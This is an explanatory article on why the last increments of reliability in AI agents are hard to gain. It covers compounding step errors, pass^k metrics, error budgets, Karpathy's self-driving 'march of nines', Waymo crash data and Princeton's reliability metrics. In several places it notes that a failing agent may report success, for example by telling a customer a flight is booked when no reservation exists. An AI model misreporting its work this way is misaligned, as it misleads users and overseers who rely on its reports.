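# The nines problem: why the last increments of reliability in AI systems are hard to gain

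## What a nine is and how small errors add up

The nines problem is the difficulty of turning an AI system that usually works into one that almost always works. It arises mainly with AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser, a database or a code editor. An agent that rebooks flights for an airline's customers makes a convincing demonstration if it handles nine requests in ten correctly. But if the airline gave it a million requests and no supervision, there would be a hundred thousand botched bookings to sort out. Researchers and engineers disagree about how much work it takes to get from usually working to almost always working, and about what kind of work it is.

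The success rate is the share of attempts at a task, or at one step of it, that end correctly. The failure rate (or error rate) is one minus the success rate. A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so called because each cut adds a nine to the success rate, as in 90%, 99% and 99.9%.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 |
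| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 |

For values in between, the number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, so 95% is about 1.3 nines and 99.5% about 2.3.

The count comes from engineering, where it usually describes uptime, the share of time that a service is running. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's book on running large online services, gives the standard example of a service with a 99.99% target, which can be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Google has mostly stopped using uptime, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. It counts requests instead, so a service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target. Google's *Implementing SLOs* (an SLO, or service level objective, is a reliability target) generalizes this to good events divided by total events.

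That definition applies to an agent if the event is a task and "good" means that the agent did it correctly. But an agent's failures can be hard to detect, because a web server that fails a request normally returns an error, whereas an agent that fails may report success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer their flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

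Percentage points are a poor guide to progress on this scale. Going from 90% to 99% gains nine points and going from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.9, but each step cuts failures tenfold. Points do reflect the number of failures prevented, which per million tasks is 90,000 for the first step and 9,000 for the second. If every failure costs the same small sum, the second step is worth less. In Google's example of a service with $1 million in revenue and requests of equal value, going from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in $900. The tenfold cut matters more when a single failure is very expensive, or when a task has many steps that all have to go right.

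### Many steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, and all n right with probability pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows, even when p is high.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
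| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with 99% reliability per step is more likely than not to fail once the task reaches 69 steps. The table also shows that making a task ten times longer removes one nine. To finish 100 steps with 99% success, an agent needs a success rate at each step equal to the hundredth root of 0.99, or about 99.99%, which is two nines more than the user wants for the whole task. When the overall failure rate is small, it roughly equals the failure rate per step times the number of steps.

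Nikhil Mungel, an engineer, applies this to office work in a guest post for VentureBeat. A company that runs a ten-step workflow ten times a day would see about 6.5 interruptions a day if each step were 90% reliable, one a day at 99%, and one every ten days at 99.9%. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses the same formula to calculate how often a person has to check on an agent. If the person wants each unsupervised stretch to succeed at least 80% of the time, the agent can run for 4 steps at 95% reliability per step, 22 steps at 99% and 223 steps at 99.9%. By this formula, an extra nine lets the agent run unsupervised for roughly ten times as many steps.

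### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the final answer is right only if every step is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out both assumptions formally, but neither holds very well for agents.

Independence fails because language models' errors cluster. A model that misreads an instruction early on will also get everything that depends on it wrong. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats pⁿ as an intuition pump rather than a precise bound. For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right on 100-step tasks, the formula gives a completion rate of 37%. The actual rate would be 99% if the agent misread one task in every hundred, got all of that task's steps wrong, and made no other errors. It would be zero if the agent made exactly one error in every task.

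Bunching therefore tends to make pⁿ too low if p is an average over all steps. *Toward Epistemic Stability* also holds that a cascade of errors can push the true figure below pⁿ, but this looks like a mistake, because once a first error has spoiled a run, later errors cannot spoil it again. A rise in the chance of a first error as the run goes on would push the figure below pⁿ, so a good deal depends on how the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far, behaves in practice.

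The assumption that one failed step ends the task is sometimes fair. In 2026 a practitioner writing for O'Reilly Radar had ChatGPT 5.3 Instant keep a running score through seven word-counting steps. The score also determined what the model had to do next. In one run the model miscounted at the first step but counted correctly at the other six. It still finished on 44 instead of 60, because the wrong score had turned a subtraction into a multiplication. The practitioner had told the model not to show its reasoning, which removed one of its usual ways of catching errors.

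In most real tasks, some errors can be repaired. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the line, so the bad step delays the task but doesn't make it fail. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance at each step of noticing and undoing the contamination, about 60% survive, even though the error rate in clean runs is the same. The parameters are made up, but the example shows that repairing errors, as well as making fewer of them, can help an agent finish a long task.

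Repair has its own failure modes, for which *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula. Let a checker catch a share c of wrong steps and fix a share r of those it catches. Let it also raise a false alarm on a share f of correct steps and, in a share b of those cases, break what was fine. The success rate per step then becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

and the checker helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. Suppose it catches 80% of errors and fixes 80% of those, while it questions 5% of correct steps and ruins a fifth of the ones it questions. For an agent at 95% per step, this checker raises the rate to about 97%, and success over ten steps goes from 60% to 76%. Give the same checker to an agent at 99% and the rate drops to 98.7%, because there are now so few errors to catch that the false alarms do more damage than the repairs do good. A checker that was worth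 having for the first nine or two can stand in the way of the next.

Wang and colleagues examined how agents handled errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share the work. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, the study cannot show how often agents repair their errors.

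### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that completes every step of a task once may still fail the same task on another attempt. Over k independent attempts, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k. In the benchmark, an agent acts as a customer-service clerk for a shop or an airline. It talks with a customer played by another language model, looks things up and makes changes through database tools, and has to follow a written policy. A program then checks that the final state of the database matches the one correct result and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

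To estimate pass^k, the testers run each task m times, count the c successes, and compute C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and the testers average it over the tasks. For pass@k, they compute 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k). If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, its estimated pass@2 is 96% and its estimated pass^2 is 54%.

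pass@k is the more flattering number by a wide margin. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, observes that a six-sided die for which only a six counts as passing has a pass@10 of 83%. He allows that the measure makes sense where tasks are simple, the checking is reliable and no person has to sit through the failed attempts. Anthropic's advice is similar: pass@k for tools where one success is enough, pass^k for agents whose users expect the same behaviour every time.

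In the original τ-bench experiments, the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks at a single attempt, and its pass^8 was under 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so its successes must have been concentrated on certain tasks that it got right nearly every time. These scores are now out of date. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, an aggregator page, lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the telecom tasks of the successor benchmark, though those are different tasks.

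Agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest. Both have one nine. The first has a pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts succeed) of 43% and a pass@8 (the chance that at least one succeeds) of practically 100%, while the second scores 90% on both. Which is better depends on the use. Retrying helps the first agent, provided that someone can recognise a good attempt. It doesn't help the second, but that agent's owner can learn which requests to send to a person. A task that an agent never passes is worth checking for errors before blaming the agent, because Anthropic reports that with leading models a score of zero over many attempts most often means the task is broken. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page, uses a cleaned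 subset of the airline tasks to get a more reliable estimate.

### Error budgets

No service reaches 100%, so its owner has to decide how much failure to accept. The error budget is the number of failures a service may have in a given period. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* defines it as a rate, one minus the target. An agent that handles 50,000 tasks a month against a target of 99.9% has a budget of 50 failures. A faulty update that causes ten failures uses a fifth of that budget. At Google, a team may keep releasing new features while some budget remains. If it repeatedly exceeds the budget, releases stop while the engineers work on reliability.

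A budget of this kind counts every failure equally, though failures often differ in seriousness. In Google's example of an address book, profile pictures that sometimes fail to load are a nuisance, but showing one user's private contacts to another could justify taking the whole service down. Similarly, an agent's unhelpful answer and a refund to the wrong customer would each count as one failure, so a sensible operator would set separate targets for the two.

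There are four competing views on how an agent can meet a demanding reliability target. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving systems at Tesla, describes a "march of nines" in which each nine takes about as much work as the last. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from a Princeton group, treats reliability as something to measure and engineer separately from average accuracy. Others expect better models to bring reliability because they make fewer mistakes at every step, whether or not anyone works on reliability specifically. Papers such as *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assume that the model will err and try to build a reliable system around it by splitting tasks into small steps and correcting errors as they occur.

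## The argument from driverless cars that each nine costs the same work

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and he says many of his intuitions about AI come from those years. He explained the march of nines in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had asked why self-driving took a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to cars on the road. Karpathy replied that a system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and that the second, third, fourth and fifth each take the same amount of work. During his time at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more still to go.

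On this account, each nine takes the same work but prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before, so the work per prevented failure rises tenfold each time. Progress can seem to stall even when engineers are adding nines as fast as ever. Karpathy's Tesla figure comes to 20 to 30 months per nine, so at that pace the four nines between 90% and 99.999% would take about seven to ten years. His figure is a loose recollection, and he didn't say what counted as a failure or whether he was counting per mile or per trip.

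The work continues because, Karpathy says, a product runs into many separate "pockets of behavior that need patching" once it moves beyond a demonstration. Engineers call this the long tail, meaning situations that are each rare but together make up a large share of failures. Tesla, for example, recently extended the hours of its robotaxis in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when someone asked Elon Musk why they couldn't run later, he said Tesla was still working on pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Few rides involve a kitten, but a car that drives all night in a large city will eventually meet one, along with many other things its engineers didn't plan for.

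Karpathy limits the argument to work in which failure does serious harm. He says that in many jobs it does not, and that the gap between demonstration and product is smaller in those jobs. He exempts much of "vibe coding", in which someone lets a model write a program and barely looks at the code. But he includes production software, because one mistake can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. A car can injure or kill, but he thinks the harm that bad software can do is almost unbounded.

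Patel pointed out that a human driver makes a mistake roughly every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without one. He added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would do seven years' worth of work in far less time. Karpathy thought software was in some ways the harder problem, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do, while general software engineering covers a wider range of work.

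How bad a failure would be determines how many nines a product needs, but not how much work each nine takes. A hobbyist's coding agent may be useful with only one nine, but if its owner later wants three, the low stakes don't make the other two easier to reach.

### From a faultless ride to a public service

Driverless cars have had a long gap between demonstration and product. Karpathy dates the start of that gap to 1986, when a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. In about 2014, a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, took him around Palo Alto in a car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. One perfect ride was little evidence of reliability, because a car that fails on one ride in ten still drives perfectly on the other nine.

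Google had started the project in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles the year after that, and in 2024 it started running on a limited scale in Austin. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The Phoenix service opened about six years after Karpathy's ride and 34 years after the truck.

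Even then the service was tiny. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 with no human driver, compared with 20.9 million in 2024. In California, CPUC, the state commission that licenses paid rides, recorded an average of under 10,000 driverless passenger miles a quarter until late 2022. Growth since then has been fast, with Waymo reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the increase at about 50 million a quarter. The company has 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez, 2026).

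In the interview Karpathy objected to saying that self-driving had taken a decade, because it wasn't finished and wouldn't be until people no longer needed a driving licence. He said that Waymo had very few cars because they didn't pay for themselves, and that Tesla's approach would scale better. The fleet figures have weakened his point about the number of cars. Whether the cars pay for themselves is harder to check, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Tesla claimed ten million robotaxi miles in December 2026, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company didn't make clear whether these include miles with a human supervisor.

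### The crash record

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons between the crash rates of its driverless cars and human drivers. They calculate the driverless rate by dividing the number of crashes that the company must report to the federal road safety regulator by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They calculate the human rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas and types of road.

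The early papers had few injury crashes to count. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, covered one million miles with no reported injuries. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 and found 0.41 crashes with an injury per million miles, or three in total.

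By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, reports that they had significantly lower rates than human drivers of three kinds of crash: those with any injury, those in which an airbag went off, and those with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

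These are Waymo's own studies, so an independent check matters. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, examined crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The main difficulty was that driverless car companies had to report every scrape, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. So the researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 incidents involving highly automated cars from all companies, 22% definitely or possibly met that standard in their judgment. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the incidents that met it, in about 50 million miles.

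Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Its crash rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (ratio 0.19, interval 0.11 to 0.32). The rate for crashes of all kinds was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about the same as for human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there to count.

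Teoh and colleagues add several cautions. Judging an incident from a short description is subjective. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups probably did different kinds of driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo was empty, so fewer people could have been injured. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it isn't necessarily as safe as a careful driver.

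Waymo's latest figures, up to June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as the IIHS result, but the two comparisons use very different baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts the number at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and it adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. IIHS did neither, but it excluded more of Waymo's minor incidents. Both methods are defensible, and both show Waymo doing much better than human drivers, but the absolute crash rates depend heavily on which method is used.

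The rates can be converted to nines by treating each mile as a separate task. The crash figures below are Waymo's. The first row is based on Hubbard's count of the times Waymo's remote staff helped a car in California in the third quarter of 2026.

| Event | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo, nines per mile | Human drivers, per million miles | Human drivers, nines per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with remote assistance | 4,900 | 2.3 | – | – |
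| Crash with an injury | 0.67 | 6.2 | 3.77 | 5.4 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 6.5 | 1.61 | 5.8 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 8.0 | 0.21 | 6.7 |

The same car has two nines or eight, depending on what counts as a failure, though the figure of eight is based on only about three crashes. For injuries, its advantage over human drivers is about three-quarters of a nine. That is a large benefit to public health but a small step on Karpathy's scale. The small gain suggests that most of the progress in nines was catching up with human drivers, who are very reliable per mile.

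### Remote help and rare situations

Karpathy suspects that the empty driver's seat is misleading. He said that companies have moved the person out of sight, to elaborate centres from which staff help the cars. He admitted that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system.

Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four for every hundred rides, or one about every 200 miles, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The stops are too rare for people to be driving the cars remotely, but frequent enough that the service couldn't run without remote workers. For example, according to a Waymo filing, a car at a dark traffic signal should treat the junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it's safe to proceed.

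Much of the service's reliability therefore comes from cars recognising situations they may not be able to handle, stopping, and getting an answer. This works best when cars need help at different times. The filing concerns 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco and 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area at some point during the outage. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet run the same software, so dark junctions can lead hundreds of them to request help from the same staff on the same afternoon.

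A worse setback came in 2023, when a car from Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October, and Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2025) lists Waymo as the only company with permission to run paid robotaxis in California from 2024 onward. The incident would have added only one crash to a count that treats all crashes alike. How many nines Cruise had is unknown, because it didn't publish the mileage that Teoh and colleagues would have needed to calculate a rate.

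In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites, though Arizona Daily Star's *Data* found no crash of that kind in federal records for Phoenix. The cars began to return to freeways at the end of July. In November, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California had called the cars an "imminent hazard" and taken them off its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

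This was hard to foresee from the good crash record, because the comparisons with human drivers exclude freeways. Waymo had reached its nines on city streets, and they didn't fully carry over to a road with cones, shifted lanes and traffic at 65 mph. Karpathy's account would lead us to expect this, since new conditions bring new rare situations that developers have to work through.

### Years and money per nine

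None of this tests the central claim that every nine takes the same work. A test would require a failure rate measured in the same way over many years, in unchanging conditions, alongside a record of the effort spent. No public series of this kind exists.

The best-known candidate is the set of disengagement reports that companies testing self-driving cars file with California's motor vehicle department. A disengagement occurs when the automation gives up control or the safety driver takes over. A news report reproduced in techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* lists rates for that year of 0.50 disengagements per thousand miles for Zoox, 0.97 for Nuro and 0.98 for Pony.ai. The 48 companies that reported drove about two million autonomous miles in total.

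Such figures are poor evidence of how many nines a company has gained over the years. A company can lower its disengagement rate by testing on quiet roads or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, and a company that deliberately looks for difficult streets will appear to get worse. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, so the rate could fall tenfold with little change in danger. The reports also cover test driving rather than commercial service. Tesla, the one company for which Karpathy offers a number, reported no autonomous miles and said that it tested its software by collecting data from customers' cars instead.

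Crash rates are better evidence, though they cover a short period. In a worked example on its website, Waymo gives 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in its first 71.1 million driverless miles, which it completed in the first half of 2025. By June 2026 the totals were 79 crashes and 271.3 million miles. The rate fell from 0.48 per million miles over the first 71.1 million to about 0.22 over the rest. If Waymo counted the same way throughout, it cut the rate by about half, or a third of a nine, in about a year and a half. At face value that is four or five years per nine, slower than Karpathy's estimate for Tesla.

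But the mix of cities where the cars drove changed over that time, and a car's crash rate doesn't depend only on its own software. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. It was standing still in 28 of the 64. Better software can avoid some of these crashes, but no work on the car will stop other drivers from running into the back of it. This series will therefore probably flatten even if the engineers are still gaining nines on the errors they control.

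A 2017 IIHS study found that Google's self-driving cars had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo's paper on its first 7.1 million miles reported a 55% reduction, and the latest IIHS figure is 68%. The methods differ, but the advantage seems to have changed little in nearly a decade. During that time, Waymo removed the safety drivers and expanded the service to several large cities. Much of the work evidently went into keeping the failure rate steady as the task became harder, and a simple count of nines doesn't reflect that work.

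It is no easier to work out how much money went into each nine. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion* (2026), and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The company wants the money for cars, depots and new cities as well as engineering, and it hasn't published how much it spent on making the software more reliable.

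The record therefore supports part of Karpathy's argument. A convincing demonstration came many years before a usable service, and rare situations still cause trouble after hundreds of millions of miles. But the public data aren't enough to determine whether the fifth nine took as much work as the second or ten times as much.

### Patel's objections

Even if Karpathy is right about cars, agents might be different. Patel put three reasons to him for thinking so.

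He suggested that engineers spent much of the decade in self-driving on basic perception and common sense. They had to build a system that could recognise a person waving traffic down a road and respond sensibly without being trained for that situation. Language models now have such abilities, so putting an agent into a new line of work might be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

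Karpathy wasn't sure how much language models provide without extra work. He agreed that they bring a more general intelligence in a single system, and that a special-purpose system such as a self-driving car may even be harder to build because it doesn't emerge from something more general. But he said the models are still fallible, with many gaps to fill, and he didn't think they generalise automatically.

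The other two reasons concern speed and cost. A car has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run. Patel guessed that the limit was tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than a large language model has, and said most office work has no such limit. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but said agents would face some limits on response time too, because serving them to everyone will take a huge amount of computing.

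Patel's last point was that another robotaxi means building another car, whereas another session with an agent costs little once the model exists. Karpathy agreed almost entirely. He said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and that he would expect much faster adoption. But he added that the law, insurance and public tolerance slow the adoption of driverless cars and may slow that of agents too. People have immobilised Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them, and he expects people to obstruct agents in similar ways. He also expects agents, like the cars, to rely on remote workers whom the public doesn't see.

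### Which differences matter for agents

The low cost of copying an agent helps its sales more than its reliability. A second copy makes the same kinds of mistake as the first, so ten times as many copies produce about ten times as many failures. But more copies gather experience faster. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next ten million. A popular agent could go through ten million tasks far sooner and meet rare situations earlier, and a correction could reach every copy at once. If each nine takes a fixed amount of engineering, the extra experience wouldn't reduce that work, but it could allow the work to finish sooner.

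That advantage depends on noticing the failures, because engineers can't fix bad behaviour that nobody has found. A collision is hard to miss, and federal rules require companies to report it. But an agent that fails may report success, as with the flight that the customer believes is booked. This difference counts against agents, and neither man raised it in the discussion of self-driving.

The difference in speed probably matters more than the interview suggests. Karpathy treated it as a question about computing costs, but an agent can also use spare time to prevent errors. A car in the middle of a junction has to act within a fraction of a second, while an agent about to issue a refund can check the order again, run the problem a second time or wait an hour for a person to approve it. Waymo's remote staff show how useful a pause can be even for a car, and most office tasks allow a longer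 one. The benefit shrinks if the agent doesn't know when to pause, or if it needs so much help that hiring a person would make as much sense.

The objection about common sense is the most important of the three because it concerns the amount of work itself. Waymo's expansion offers some evidence on Patel's comparison with a new city. In Austin, where IIHS had found no advantage over human drivers in roughly the first half a million miles, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles. In Atlanta, it reports 87% fewer over 8.6 million. Those results took a couple of years at most, so Patel seems right that a capable system can move to a new city without starting again.

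Freeways are the counterexample, because they were a new kind of driving rather than a new place. Construction zones were still keeping Waymo's cars off them in November 2026, six years after the public service began. For an agent, a second airline with a similar booking system may be like Austin, while a request that combines a cancelled flight, a death in the family and a foreign court order may be more like a freeway construction zone. The work needed to make agents reliable will depend on how many of their tasks are of the second kind, and we can't learn that in advance from driverless cars.

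## The argument that reliability needs its own engineering

Karpathy and Patel both treat reliability as one number, the share of attempts that succeed. A Princeton University group that includes Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan thinks this number leaves out much of what an agent's owner needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which the group presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that reliability is separate from average success and has improved much more slowly. It concludes that developers need to measure reliability and design for it, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power.

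The group uses "accuracy" to mean the success rate and "reliability" to mean how an agent behaves across repeated attempts, changed conditions and failures. In *New Paper*, a post about an early draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy is about how often an agent fails and reliability is about how it fails. Suppose two agents manage a company's files and each gets 80% of its tasks right. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes one. They have the same accuracy, but the second is worth less to the company.

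### Four qualities from safety engineering

The group surveyed how safety-critical industries test their systems and found four recurring concerns. The first is consistency, which means doing the same thing each time the same situation occurs. Regulators expect flight-critical software to behave deterministically, whereas an airline's AI agent might approve the same refund request on only three of five attempts.

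Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change. Aviation engineers test for it by exposing sensors to extreme temperatures. An AI agent has to cope with a database that times out, a date in a new format, or a customer who asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Predictability means knowing when a system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor can go wrong and estimate the probability of each. An agent can help by honestly estimating whether it got a task right.

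Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is about how much damage failures do. American aviation rules set a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or nine nines of reliability per hour, but allow minor faults to happen far more often.

An appendix to the paper concedes that the comparison with these industries is incomplete. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and limits on the operating conditions. Agents have none of these, because they may meet any web page, tool or instruction. The paper therefore presents its metrics as a first step towards such a definition, and a good score doesn't guarantee reliability in the way that aircraft certification does.

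*ReliabilityBench* (2026) divides reliability differently, into three dimensions beginning with consistency, but it addresses the same practical problems: users who phrase requests differently, interfaces that sometimes fail, and data formats that change.

### Measuring consistency

The Princeton group has twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1. To measure outcome consistency, the easiest to work through, testers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0.

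An agent that attempts three tasks five times each might succeed five times on the first, four times on the second and never on the third. Its consistency scores would be 1, 0.36 and 1, for an average of 0.79. A second agent that succeeds three times in five on every task would average only 0.04, even though both agents have an accuracy of 60%.

The formula comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Dividing the variance by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

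The first draft of the paper used a different formula for outcome consistency, in which four readers spotted an error. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard of the results, the old formula gave zero to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The first agent described above would have scored 0.67, because a task with four successes in five counted as zero. The draft reported outcome consistency between 0.30 and 0.75, but the corrected scores, which also cover newer models, range from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents are therefore considerably more consistent than the first reports of the study suggested.

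### The experiment

The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The group tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent acts as a customer-service clerk. The group used only the 26 of its tasks that other researchers had verified.

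The paper describes five runs of each task under identical conditions. The testers then changed the conditions in several ways:

- They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions.
- They made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%.
- They changed the names and data formats that the tools used.

After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. A language model read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious any violations were.

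The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average. The 15 agents' scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87, while their accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%.

The table compares the weakest model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2026. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures come from its *Benchmark* page. Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the comparison exaggerates how much models improved in two years.

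| | Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Share of runs with no rule broken | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
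| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

### Consistency has improved least

GPT-5.5 is four to five times as accurate as Haiku, but its outcome consistency is only slightly higher on τ-bench and much lower on GAIA. The researchers take the weak progress on consistency as evidence that improving a model doesn't automatically make it dependable. They also find that larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones, and suggest this is because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

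But much of Haiku's consistency came from failing the same tasks every time. The τ-bench figures for both models fit three runs per task rather than the five the paper describes. If there were three, Haiku got the same result every time on 19 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21, but Haiku can have passed at most three tasks on all three runs, while GPT-5.5 must have passed at least 18. Pass^3, the chance that three attempts all succeed, would then have risen from at most 12% to at least 69%. Outcome consistency does not capture this rise, which would matter to an airline deciding whether to use the agent.

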